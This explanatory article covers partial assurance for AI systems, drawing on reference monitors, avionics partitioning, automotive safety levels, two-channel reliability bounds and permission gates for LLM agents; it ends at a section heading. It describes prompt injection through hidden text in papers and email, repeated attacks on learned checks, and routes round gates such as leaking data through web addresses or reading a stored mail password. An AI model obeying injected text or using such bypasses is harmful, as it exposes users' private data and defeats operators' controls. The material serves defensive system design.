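# Can an AI system be partitioned so that only some components need strong assurance?

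## What it means to assure only part of an AI system

An AI system in everyday use is seldom just a model. A company that sells an assistant based on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, surrounds that model with other software. This includes filters on its inputs and outputs, rules about which tools it may use, a closed environment for the code it writes, and a process that monitors the whole system. Engineers call this arrangement a stack. Most of its parts are fairly ordinary software, but the model is not, and it is the part that anyone can prove the least about.

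Partial assurance aims to support a claim about the safety of a whole AI system with strong evidence about only a few of its parts, even though the model itself remains as doubtful as before. Computer security has used this idea since around 1970, and engineers of cars, aircraft and reactors have their own versions. How far it applies to AI depends on what one wants to claim about the system.

### One request, from start to finish

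Suppose an assistant can read web pages and its user's email, run code, and send messages. The user types a request to add up the invoices that arrived by email this month, convert them at the rates on the bank's web page, and send the total to the user's accountant.

The request first goes to an input classifier. This is a safety classifier, a trained model that scores text for some kind of harm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the text. A question about invoices gets through, and the base model receives it with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant.

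The base model then produces text. Some of it is addressed to the user, and some consists of tool calls, such as requests to search the mailbox for invoices, open a page or run a script. The model cannot carry out these calls itself. A surrounding program reads each call, performs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes agentic computing as models calling tools in a loop on a person's behalf.

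Tool permissions are rules in ordinary code that check each call before it is executed. They might allow the assistant to read mail but not delete it, or to send messages only to listed addresses. The script that adds up the invoices runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. An output classifier scores the finished text before anyone receives it. A monitor tracks what the system does and raises an alarm or stops it. One kind of monitor is a second language model that reviews each proposed command before it runs. Many production systems use one, according to *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents that work in a command-line terminal.

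The actual path is a loop, so a task with ten tool calls goes through the permission rules ten times, and the monitor may check every step. The mail and the web page enter the model's input after the input classifier has checked the user's request, so the classifier doesn't check them unless the company also runs it on tool results.

That matters because strangers wrote the mail and the web page. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) describe a researcher who asks an agent to summarise some papers, one of which contains white text on a white background. The researcher can't see the text, but the model reads it as an instruction to open sensitive files and send them out. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu identify three conditions that together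 make it dangerous: untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. The assistant with the invoices meets all three in its ordinary work.

Some of the checks along this path are deterministic. They are ordinary code or hardware that always gives the same result for the same input, such as a test of whether an address is on the list. Others are learned checks, which are trained models whose results are correct only with some probability. The permissions and the sandbox are deterministic, both classifiers are learned checks, and a monitor can be either. A boundary is any interface where a check of either kind inspects or limits data, actions or authority.

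### Why testing a network proves less than verifying a program

Assurance is justified confidence, from evidence and argument, that a component or system has a stated property. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which approaches AI from the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft controls, quantifies assurance. For example, a system might count as assured if there are good reasons to believe that it shows some harmful behaviour no more than once in a million demands. The property has to be definite, because a statement like "the assistant is safe" is too vague to check. A safety claim states precisely what the system must not do, the conditions under which this holds, and the level of confidence required.

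Testing is the obvious way to get evidence. Suppose the assistant violates a claim with probability $p$ on each request, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ test requests show no violation is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. To be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below one in a million, a tester needs about $n = 3/p$, or three million, requests without a violation.

For aircraft, establishing safety by testing alone is impractical. Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure at about $10^{-9}$ per hour, and supporting that by testing alone would take around $10^9$ hours, or 115,000 years. Even testing a thousand copies at once would take more than a century. Certifiers rely instead on examining the design, which gives them some confidence, before any test, that the system has no faults. This prior confidence makes failure-free testing stronger evidence.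 Without it, $n$ hours free of failure support only an even chance of another $n$ such hours. If the engineers were already 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, the same $n$ hours make it likely that about $10n$ more will follow. A manufacturer who needs confidence for the first $10^5$ hours of service then needs only $10^4$ hours of testing.

Nobody writes down how a neural network should behave in each case. Training produces its behaviour from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and inspecting those values does not give a certifier the understanding that a design would. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to show that such a component is free of faults, so they look for ways to trust it less.

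A large AI developer can run three million automated requests, though, so at one in a million the assumptions behind the count are harder to meet than the count itself. The test requests must be a random sample of real use, somebody must judge every result correctly, and the future must resemble the past. Lampson (2020), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, remarks that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use visits very few of the states a system can be in. Attackers look for the other states, so their requests are not a random sample of ordinary use.

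This search succeeds quickly against a learned check. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine one that correctly denies access 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts then has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63 per cent, of getting through at least once, and one who learns from each refusal should do better. They also object that language models are random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. This seems the lesser problem, because an operator can remove most of the randomness and the network will still make inexplicable mistakes, though it will repeat them consistently.

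To enforce the rule that the assistant may send mail only to approved addresses, a program mainly has to compare one string with a list. A programmer can specify the correct result in a line of logic, then prove that the code produces it for every possible string. Because the proof covers every input, an attacker can't defeat the comparison by finding a string that testers missed. The policy engine in *Tether* uses this approach on a larger scale. Its policy has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the verified policy compiles directly into the monitoring program.

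Proof is also limited, because it only shows that code meets a specification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforcing a policy on an AI agent does not establish that the policy captures what users meant, and that how to verify this remains an open research problem. If the list contains a wrong address, a proven checker will always let mail through to it.

### Security kernels and the reference monitor

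If people can verify only small programs, it makes sense to put everything critical into a small program. The designers of early time-sharing computers, which many people used at once, reached this conclusion quickly. In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, Weissman set out to isolate the security mechanism from the rest of the system so that people could check that it was correct and complete.

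Weissman later sat on the panel behind *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which gave the idea its lasting form. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson's panel had to assume that one of those people was hostile and would write a program to subvert the operating system. Testers known as tiger teams had been trying to do the same, and every known team had broken in. Anderson still thought little of the method, because a team's failure would show only that the system's security was unknown.

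The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program refers to a file, a device or another program, a mechanism compares that reference with a table of who may do what to which object, and lets it proceed or not. Anderson attached three conditions:

- The mechanism must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must satisfy the conditions themselves.
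- It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases. In the study's second volume Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

The Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the day, shows how the conditions work together. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could not itself qualify as the reference monitor because, with its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several penetration exercises against it had also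 succeeded, which suggests that it was not protected from tampering.

Anderson called the software that carries out the checking and access control a security kernel. Meeting the standard turned out to take a lot of work. It was 2009 before researchers completed a proof that a general-purpose operating-system kernel, seL4, does what its specification requires, and seL4 is tiny compared with ordinary operating systems.

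Many useful systems had no kernel of this kind, so the US Defense Department's Computer Security Center used a broader term, "trusted computing base", in its criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems. The term covers all the components that must work correctly for a given safety claim to hold, whatever their size. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the rest as a much larger amount of software that can misbehave without affecting security. Each component in that group is "untrusted", which means that it can behave in any way without breaking the claim, not that it is under suspicion.

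Lampson and colleagues add that an untrusted component can still make the system wrongly refuse an action, though not wrongly allow one. For the assistant, this means that a confused or hijacked model may well fail to send the accountant anything, and partial assurance does not protect the user against that.

Bloomfield and Rushby use "partitioning" to mean dividing a system so that the critical part is small and shielded from the rest. It works best when designers do it from the start. The Center placed systems with security added later in its lower classes, because their trusted computing base extends over much of the system and evaluators have little to rely on except tests. An AI stack with filters around a finished model can resemble such a system. Whether it is one depends on whether the model has the authority that a claim is about. The assistant's model can output a request to send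 a message, but if separate code holds the mail password and checks each address, the model cannot send one itself.

### Trusted for what?

A trusted computing base can be defined only relative to a claim. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, compares security with legality. An act that is legal in Britain may be illegal in the United States, so no act is legal in general. Likewise, a trusted system must be trusted for something.

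Changing the claim changes the trusted computing base, sometimes by a lot. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson considers an office network whose machines may browse the web but may not use any other internet service or accept connections from outside. If the firewall is the only way out of the building, it is the trusted computing base. If the policy also forbids running software from the internet on the machines, the base also includes the browser on every desk and the settings that disable downloads. Lampson insists on counting settings because they differ at every installation, less skilled people usually make them, and they should be expected to be wrong. The assistant's list of approved addresses is one of these settings.

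Recent papers on AI agents appear to disagree about whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base. *Kairos* (2026) limits the base to the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer, and assumes the agent may be fully adversarial. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the base in nearly the same way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt, even though it also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation. Christodorescu and colleagues find that the model is central to the base in many current systems, and doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component so hard to predict.

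Most of the disagreement arises because the two trusted bases serve different purposes. *Kairos* is concerned with effects that leave an isolated environment, and a monitor at the only exit can block those whatever the model does. *SoK* includes any component whose compromise undermines system security, which clearly covers the model. Even *Kairos* has to make an exception for the model provider. Its models run on the provider's computers, so it treats the channel to the provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. A provider that leaked what it received would defeat the scheme without compromising the monitor.

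A component is either in a trusted computing base or outside it, but in real stacks that line is often blurred. If two classifiers look for the same kind of dangerous request and one fails, the other may still catch most of them. Safety load describes the degree to which a safety claim depends on one component, measured by how much the risk rises if that component fails. Suppose private files leak on one request in a million when the address check works and on one in a hundred when it is broken. The check then carries a heavy load for the claim that files do not leak, but none for the claim that the assistant's code is free of errors.

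### Four claims about the assistant

The operator of the assistant might want to make any of these claims about it:

- The data claim: no private file goes to an address the user has not approved.
- The containment claim: code that the assistant runs changes nothing outside its folder and contacts no host that is not on a list.
- The content claim: the assistant gives no substantial help towards a biological weapon.
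- The quality claim: the assistant's code and advice contain no serious hidden error.

Each claim still needs its conditions and its level of confidence, which will differ between claims. For the data claim, the likely adversary is a stranger who plants instructions in an email or on a web page, and the user is the person to protect. For the content claim, the user may be the adversary. The quality claim can fail without any adversary.

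Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security from overall safety, and the distinction is relevant to all four. Authorization security means the system performs no action that the user or the context does not permit. Overall safety means no harm results, even from permitted actions. They argue that deterministic checks outside the model can guarantee authorization security for every action that passes through them. They do not claim that these checks guarantee overall safety, since someone with permission to send mail can still send harmful mail.

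The four claims differ in how far a simple outside check can decide them. A few lines of code can check whether an address or a host is on a list, and whether a file is inside a folder. Whether an answer gives substantial help towards a weapon depends on what the text means and what the reader already knows. To find a serious error that nobody has noticed, a checker may have to redo the work.

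## A complex component beside a simple checker

Engineers of aircraft, cars and reactors often need a component that is too complex to verify. A common solution is to put a much simpler component beside it and base the safety claim on the simple one. This is legitimate only if the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and the simple one can keep the system safe on its own.

### Partitions in aircraft

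Airliners used to have a separate computer for each flight function, such as the autopilot or the displays. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that this design contains faults well because the functions share little except data. But a large airliner could have as many as 50 processors, and one faulty processor might ground the plane. Designers therefore proposed running several functions on one shared computer.

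On a shared computer, a faulty function could use up the processor's time, overwrite another function's memory or send wrong commands to that function's actuators. Partitioning uses hardware and software to prevent this. Rushby's standard is that partitioning should protect each function as well as a separate computer would. It doesn't have to protect a function against a failure of the processor itself, since a function with its own computer would have the same problem.

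Partitions also make certification cheaper. Under DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software at the time, the strictest level, Level A, applied to software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophic failure. If a minor program shares a processor with a Level A program without a partition between them, a fault in the minor program could disturb the critical one, so both need Level A assurance. Rushby points out that this requirement can work against safety by discouraging designers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests. Likewise, if the scripts that the invoice assistant's model writes ran in the same process as the code that checks mail addresses, they would need as much assurance as that code.

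ARINC 653 is a standard interface between avionics programs and an operating system that runs them in partitions. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes the standard's own warning that compliance does not assure robust partitioning. The supplier has to show separately that the partitioning is robust, and how hard this is depends on what lies beneath the partitions. Designers can put one full operating system under all of them, or a minimal kernel that leaves most operating-system services to each partition. Rushby notes that with the minimal kernel, the separation relies only on the kernel and the hardware. Anderson's panel had wanted a small security kernel for much the same reason.

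### Splitting a requirement between two parts of a car

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, designers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The label QM, for quality management, marks components with no special safety requirements. The levels stand in for failure probabilities because techniques for quantifying the probability of software failure are immature, as Azevedo, Parker and colleagues explain in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*.

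If a hazard occurs only when two independent components both fail, designers may divide the hazard's level between the components. The standard counts QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the two components' levels must add up to the hazard's level. For a level D hazard, both components could have level B, or one could have D and the other QM. The second option allows a component with no safety assurance to work inside a system that meets the strictest level. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), splitting a requirement helps when an element is too complex for a high level, when raising it to that level would cost too much, or when its makers did not follow the standard. A large language model is too complex for a high level, and its makers did not follow the standard.

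If the components are not independent, both must meet the original integrity level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. Independence requires that neither cascading nor common-cause failures violate the safety goal, according to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*. In a cascading failure, a fault in one component makes another fail, while in a common-cause failure, several components fail for one shared reason. Partitions help against cascading failures, but they would not help if the assistant's model and its address check both relied on the same corrupted contact list.

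Whether a split is possible also depends on the hazard. Azevedo and colleagues analyse a car that brakes with both its electric motors and friction brakes. The car loses all braking only if both fail, so the two can share the requirement to prevent that. But either one can cause too much or too little braking by itself, so each has to meet the requirement to prevent those hazards in full.

### A simple controller in reserve

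In the Simplex architecture, the simple component can also take over the job. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but cannot verify a faster program. The fast program runs in its own virtual machine and can rearrange the list only through a verified object, which does not let it add, change or delete items. The object then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

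The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could take its place. The restriction matters as much as the check, because without it the fast program could return an ordered list of the wrong items.

In physical control, it is often impossible to tell whether a command is correct. A Simplex system instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command, and rejects the command if it might lead to instability. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which have over 25 years of use. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

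Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers anticipated. Timing is easy to overlook in an AI system, but a monitor that reviews an email only after it is sent cannot stop it from leaking data.

Simplex also needs a safe alternative. For the data claim, the assistant can refuse to send the message. But no simple, verified program can write the user's script when the model gets it wrong, so the quality claim has no safe alternative.

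### Sizewell B and the product of two probabilities

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much confidence a simple component can add. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor, so protection fails only if both systems fail. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was entirely correct, so the system was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

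Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand. B is "perfect" if it would never fail on any demand, and $p_B$ is the probability that B is not perfect. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns because engineers understand them better than design faults.

There are four possible combinations, because A either succeeds or fails and B is either perfect or imperfect. If A succeeds, the reactor shuts down whatever B is like. If A fails and B is perfect, B shuts it down. The only dangerous combination is that A fails and B is imperfect. Even then B might work, since an imperfect system may fail only rarely, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst: an imperfect B always fails when A does. This gives an upper bound:

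$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect})$$

The right-hand side equals the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect, multiplied by $p_B$. But B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, and it does not change from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows $p_A$, learning that B has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probability that A fails therefore remains $p_A$, and

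$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, illustrate this independence with two urns. In the first, each ball is a demand the system might face, and it is black if A fails on that demand. In the second, each ball is a program B's developers might have produced, and it is black if that program is imperfect. The ball drawn from one urn does not affect the ball drawn from the other.

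If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Engineers would need about 300,000 demands without a failure to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, compared with about 3,000 for A's one in 1,000.

Multiplying in this way would be wrong if B's figure were a failure rate too. Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that A and B each fail only on hard demands, independently and with probability 0.1. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying these rates would give one in a million. But both fail on a hard demand with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, so the true figure is $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. The correct formula adds a covariance term for how much the same demands are difficult for both systems, and assessors usually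 don't know its value.

### Doubt about the two numbers

So far $p_A$ and $p_B$ have been known quantities. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and one estimate can affect the other. If A fails during testing, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what the system had to do, in which case B may be wrong as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a separate probability, $C$, that some fault affects both systems. They assume that if there is such a fault, the system certainly fails:

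$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C) \times p_A \times p_B$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are estimates that exclude shared faults. In British civil nuclear systems, the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults is $10^{-5}$. With that value for $C$, the earlier example comes to about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If both $p_A$ and $p_B$ were reduced to one in 10,000, their product would fall to $10^{-8}$, but the total would still be just above $10^{-5}$.

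The two estimates also rest on different kinds of evidence. Random testing can support values of $p_A$ down to about $10^{-4}$. No test measures $p_B$ directly, so experts judge it from proofs, reviews and tests. Littlewood and Rushby think values of $p_B$ between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ are credible, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. They also mention a method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that makes no assumption about how the two estimates are related. For example, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 per cent confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$.

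Zhao and colleagues point out that a long record without failures could come from a perfect program or from one that fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection. They suggest claiming only that B is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure probability is below some small number $\varepsilon$. The bound then becomes $\varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A p_B$. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ gives about a 99 per cent chance that B never fails in service. But with $p_A$ at one in 1,000 and $p_B$ at one in 100, the same $\varepsilon$ raises the bound from $10^{-5}$ to about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. Quasi-perfection is easier to support than perfection, but $\varepsilon$ must be much smaller than this to keep the bound close to $10^{-5}$.

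### False alarms

A protection system can also shut down a healthy reactor. Since either channel can do this, adding B creates another source of false alarms.

The address check in the assistant is closer to a second design that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, in which the complex component, A, performs the whole task and a simple monitor can stop it. The product still applies to missed failures, with A's failure rate in place of $p_A$ and an allowance for sensors and other mechanisms that A and the monitor share. The monitor therefore reduces the risk a great deal even if it has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. False alarms come from the monitor alone, so A can't compensate for them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if false alarms are dangerous, the chance of imperfection may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing also shows that an imperfect monitor would rarely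 raise them.

In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and it triggered an automatic reset when the aircraft actually rolled that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would not have revealed the problem.

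Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous as well. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate component monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect the designers added this rule to avoid false alarms, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That would have shown the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

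If the address check raises a false alarm, the assistant leaves one email unsent, which does little harm. A monitor that stops a script halfway through rewriting a folder could do more harm.

### When an attacker chooses the demands

Littlewood and Rushby assume that demands arrive at random from ordinary operation. This is reasonable for a reactor, where nothing searches for the demands on which A fails, but an attacker does search for them. How this affects the bound is inferred from the derivation and is not one of their results.

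Here A is the assistant's model and B is the code that checks addresses. A stranger who plants instructions in emails can keep trying until some wording works. $p_A$ is then the attacker's chance of success, which approaches 1 with repeated attempts, however rarely the model fails in ordinary use. The bound rises to $p_B$, or to roughly $C + p_B$ if shared faults are included. With the earlier numbers, it goes from one in 100,000 to one in 100, even though neither component has changed.

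The one in 100 is the probability that B has a flaw, not the rate at which attacks succeed. If B is perfect, no attack gets through, but if it has a flaw, an attacker who finds it can get through every time, and probably against every customer who runs the same code. More attempts therefore cannot raise the attacker's chance of success above 1 per cent, whereas every further attempt against a learned check adds to the chance of success.

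A learned check cannot replace B in this argument. Its makers know that it makes some mistakes, so $p_B$ is 1. If an attacker has also pushed $p_A$ to 1, the product is 1, so there is no guarantee. The check may still stop many attacks, but only measurement can show how many. Similarly, training the model to resist attacks helps ordinary users and hinders casual attackers, but it adds little to the guarantee against someone who can keep trying.

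The checker must also get the information it needs without relying on the component it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby compare an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed region with a self-driving car. A conventional navigation system can detect whether the aircraft has left its region. A checker for the car needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets them from the neural network that also steers the car, it will miss every pedestrian that the network misses. A checker with simple sensors and emergency brakes avoids that problem, but it covers only some hazards and its interventions are abrupt.

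One suggested arrangement comes from nuclear plants, where a limitation system sits between the ordinary controls and the emergency shutdown. It makes shutdowns rarer but does not provide the safety guarantee. Learned checks in an AI stack could play the same role, reducing how often a simple guard has to intervene.

The data and containment claims resemble the aircraft's case because B can be a few lines of code. For the content claim, B would currently have to be another model. Even for the data claim, the property has to be defined carefully. If the assistant's model can put the contents of a private file into a web address and then open that address, a perfect check on mail addresses won't stop the leak.

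### What cheaper proofs change

Against an attacker, the guarantee depends mostly on $p_B$, and getting strong evidence for a low $p_B$ now takes much less labour. In May 2026, Yao (2026) still wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was too expensive for most production use, but the labour involved was already falling. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and verified the translation. People spent about two working days on the project, which would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

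By the autumn, AI was producing proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude started from existing tests that feed a library random inputs, and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. It adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, and that Claude found hundreds of bugs the random tests had missed. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging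 app Signal, down to machine instructions, in over three million lines of proof.

Anderson's condition that a reference monitor be small enough to verify therefore rules out much less than it used to. As with the other systems here, a much simpler program checks the AI's output. The proof checker's kernel accepts only valid steps, whatever the AI writes, so nobody has to read the three million lines.

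The kernel can have bugs too, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the developers of the proof language Lean responded after such bugs turned up in August. Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new kernel and proved it consistent, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. The developers then used AI to translate the kernel into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Any remaining bug is probably in the compiler or the runtime, the code that supports a program while it runs. The two languages are unlikely to share such a bug, so a user can guard against it by checking a proof with both kernels. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

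A proof about a program may also leave out the software underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a verified version of the compression library zlib, which found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports two bugs in total from 105 million runs, both outside the verified code. Proofs about compiled programs depend on less of this underlying software. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux program as the processor executes it, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof. Such a proof still depends on accurate models of the processor and Linux.

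The specification remains the hardest part to check. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives the theorem for the verified zlib, which is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original, at every compression level. A pair of programs that only copied the data would also satisfy this theorem, and it doesn't cover malformed compressed files from a stranger. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. For the assistant's address check, the specification is a line or two that its operator can read and correct. Nobody has a comparable specification for "substantial help towards a biological weapon", so the content claim cannot yet be formally proved.

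## Tool permissions and the separation of instructions from data

The address check is a small example of a permission gate, ordinary code that checks an action a model requests before the system carries it out. A gate reduces how much the system relies on the model, because the model's mistakes affect only its requests and no longer determine which actions the system takes.

Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions cannot give the same guarantee. Bhattarai and Vu attribute this to the fact that a language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Even the markers that show where the user's message begins are tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. The model has to infer which words are commands from content that the attacker partly wrote. In older systems, the processor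 checks whether a region of memory is allowed to hold a program, rather than inferring this from the bytes stored there.

Bhattarai and Vu state this as a theorem: for any such model, some attack has a nonzero probability of success. They only sketch the proof. The probability could be tiny for a well-trained model, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need it to be large.

### One call through the gate

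Suppose the assistant has added up the invoices and is ready to email the total. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model picks an action from a fixed list and fills in the arguments. A checker that contains no language model then computes

$$\sigma(\text{action}, \text{arguments}, \text{context}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

where the context includes who the user is and what the session may do. If the verdict is "allow", a trusted program turns the request into a real tool call.

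A lot of work can go into $\sigma$. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software that executes an agent's actions, for agents that keep working across many tasks. The runtime starts by resolving the arguments. The path `invoices/../private/tax.pdf` begins in the invoice folder but leads to a private one, so the check has to use the file's real location. An email can also have several recipients, and Zhang requires a check on every one, since checking only the main recipient would miss a blind copy.

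The runtime then looks up the policy. It admits a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- The process that makes the request is still active.
- The process holds a capability, a record that grants it a particular right over a particular resource.
- The limits set for the current task allow the action.
- A fixed rule or a person approves it.
- Enough of the budget for time, data and model calls remains.
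- The call goes through the function that actually touches the resource.

Because every condition must hold, a person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability. The last condition rules out the common shortcut of putting the check in a wrapper around a tool, since any code that calls the tool directly would skip the check.

Data leaving the system must pass a further test that compares its sensitivity with the recipient's clearance. The host software keeps the register of recipients, so the model cannot mark a recipient as trustworthy on its own.

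Before it sends anything, the runtime records what it is about to do and repeats the checks, because someone may have withdrawn a permission since the first check. If the computer crashes after the message is sent but before a confirmation arrives, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown. It does not send the message again because, although a duplicate email to an accountant would do little harm, a duplicate bank payment might be harmful.

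In Zhang's main evaluation, the runtime caused no unauthorised effects in 119 cases and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample of real use, they would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent. Assurance for a gate therefore has to come mostly from examining its code, as it did for Anderson's reference monitor.

### What stays in the trusted computing base

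A trusted computing base can still be large without the model in it. For Agent libOS, Zhang counts the runtime, the operating system, the Python interpreter, the database, the policies for each tool provider, whoever issues permissions, and the person who approves requests. Each tool provider is also trusted to respect its declared limits. If the operator turns on the graphical interface, the base also includes Electron (a framework for desktop programs) and everything the interface depends on. The model's output, the code it writes, and the files it reads stay outside the base.

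Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating system for agents that checks actions in four layers. It applies fixed rules first. If they cannot settle a case, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and it may ask a person to confirm. The operating system then restricts the files and network addresses that the tool can reach while it runs. Afterwards, the system compares the plan with the record of events to look for steps that the model skipped, added or only claimed to have taken.

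The paper's formal list of trusted components contains a registry that issues identities to agents, a local security kernel, three interfaces to the outside, part of the operating system, and some cryptography, but no language model. However, Zou and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that two language-model classifiers are part of the trusted computing base. One filters what the agent reads and the other evaluates doubtful actions. Nobody has yet established how well either resists attack, and full tests of the system's speed and security are also still to come.

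A learned check belongs in the trusted base if its errors can cause a wrong approval. Agent libOS also has an optional classifier, but it can only reject an action or send it to a person, never supply a missing permission. If the classifier fails, the other conditions still apply. Its errors can cause a wrong refusal but not a wrong approval, so it is untrusted in Lampson's sense. The judge in AgentKernel can let a doubtful action through, so any claim that depends on that action also depends on the judge. An operator could remove the judge from the trusted base by letting it refuse actions but never approve them, though this would send more cases to a person.

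Both designs also assume that the agent has no other route to its tools. If a script that the agent runs can read the mail password from a settings file, it can bypass the gate and send mail. Zou and colleagues leave preventing this to whoever deploys the system.

### CaMeL and the injected address

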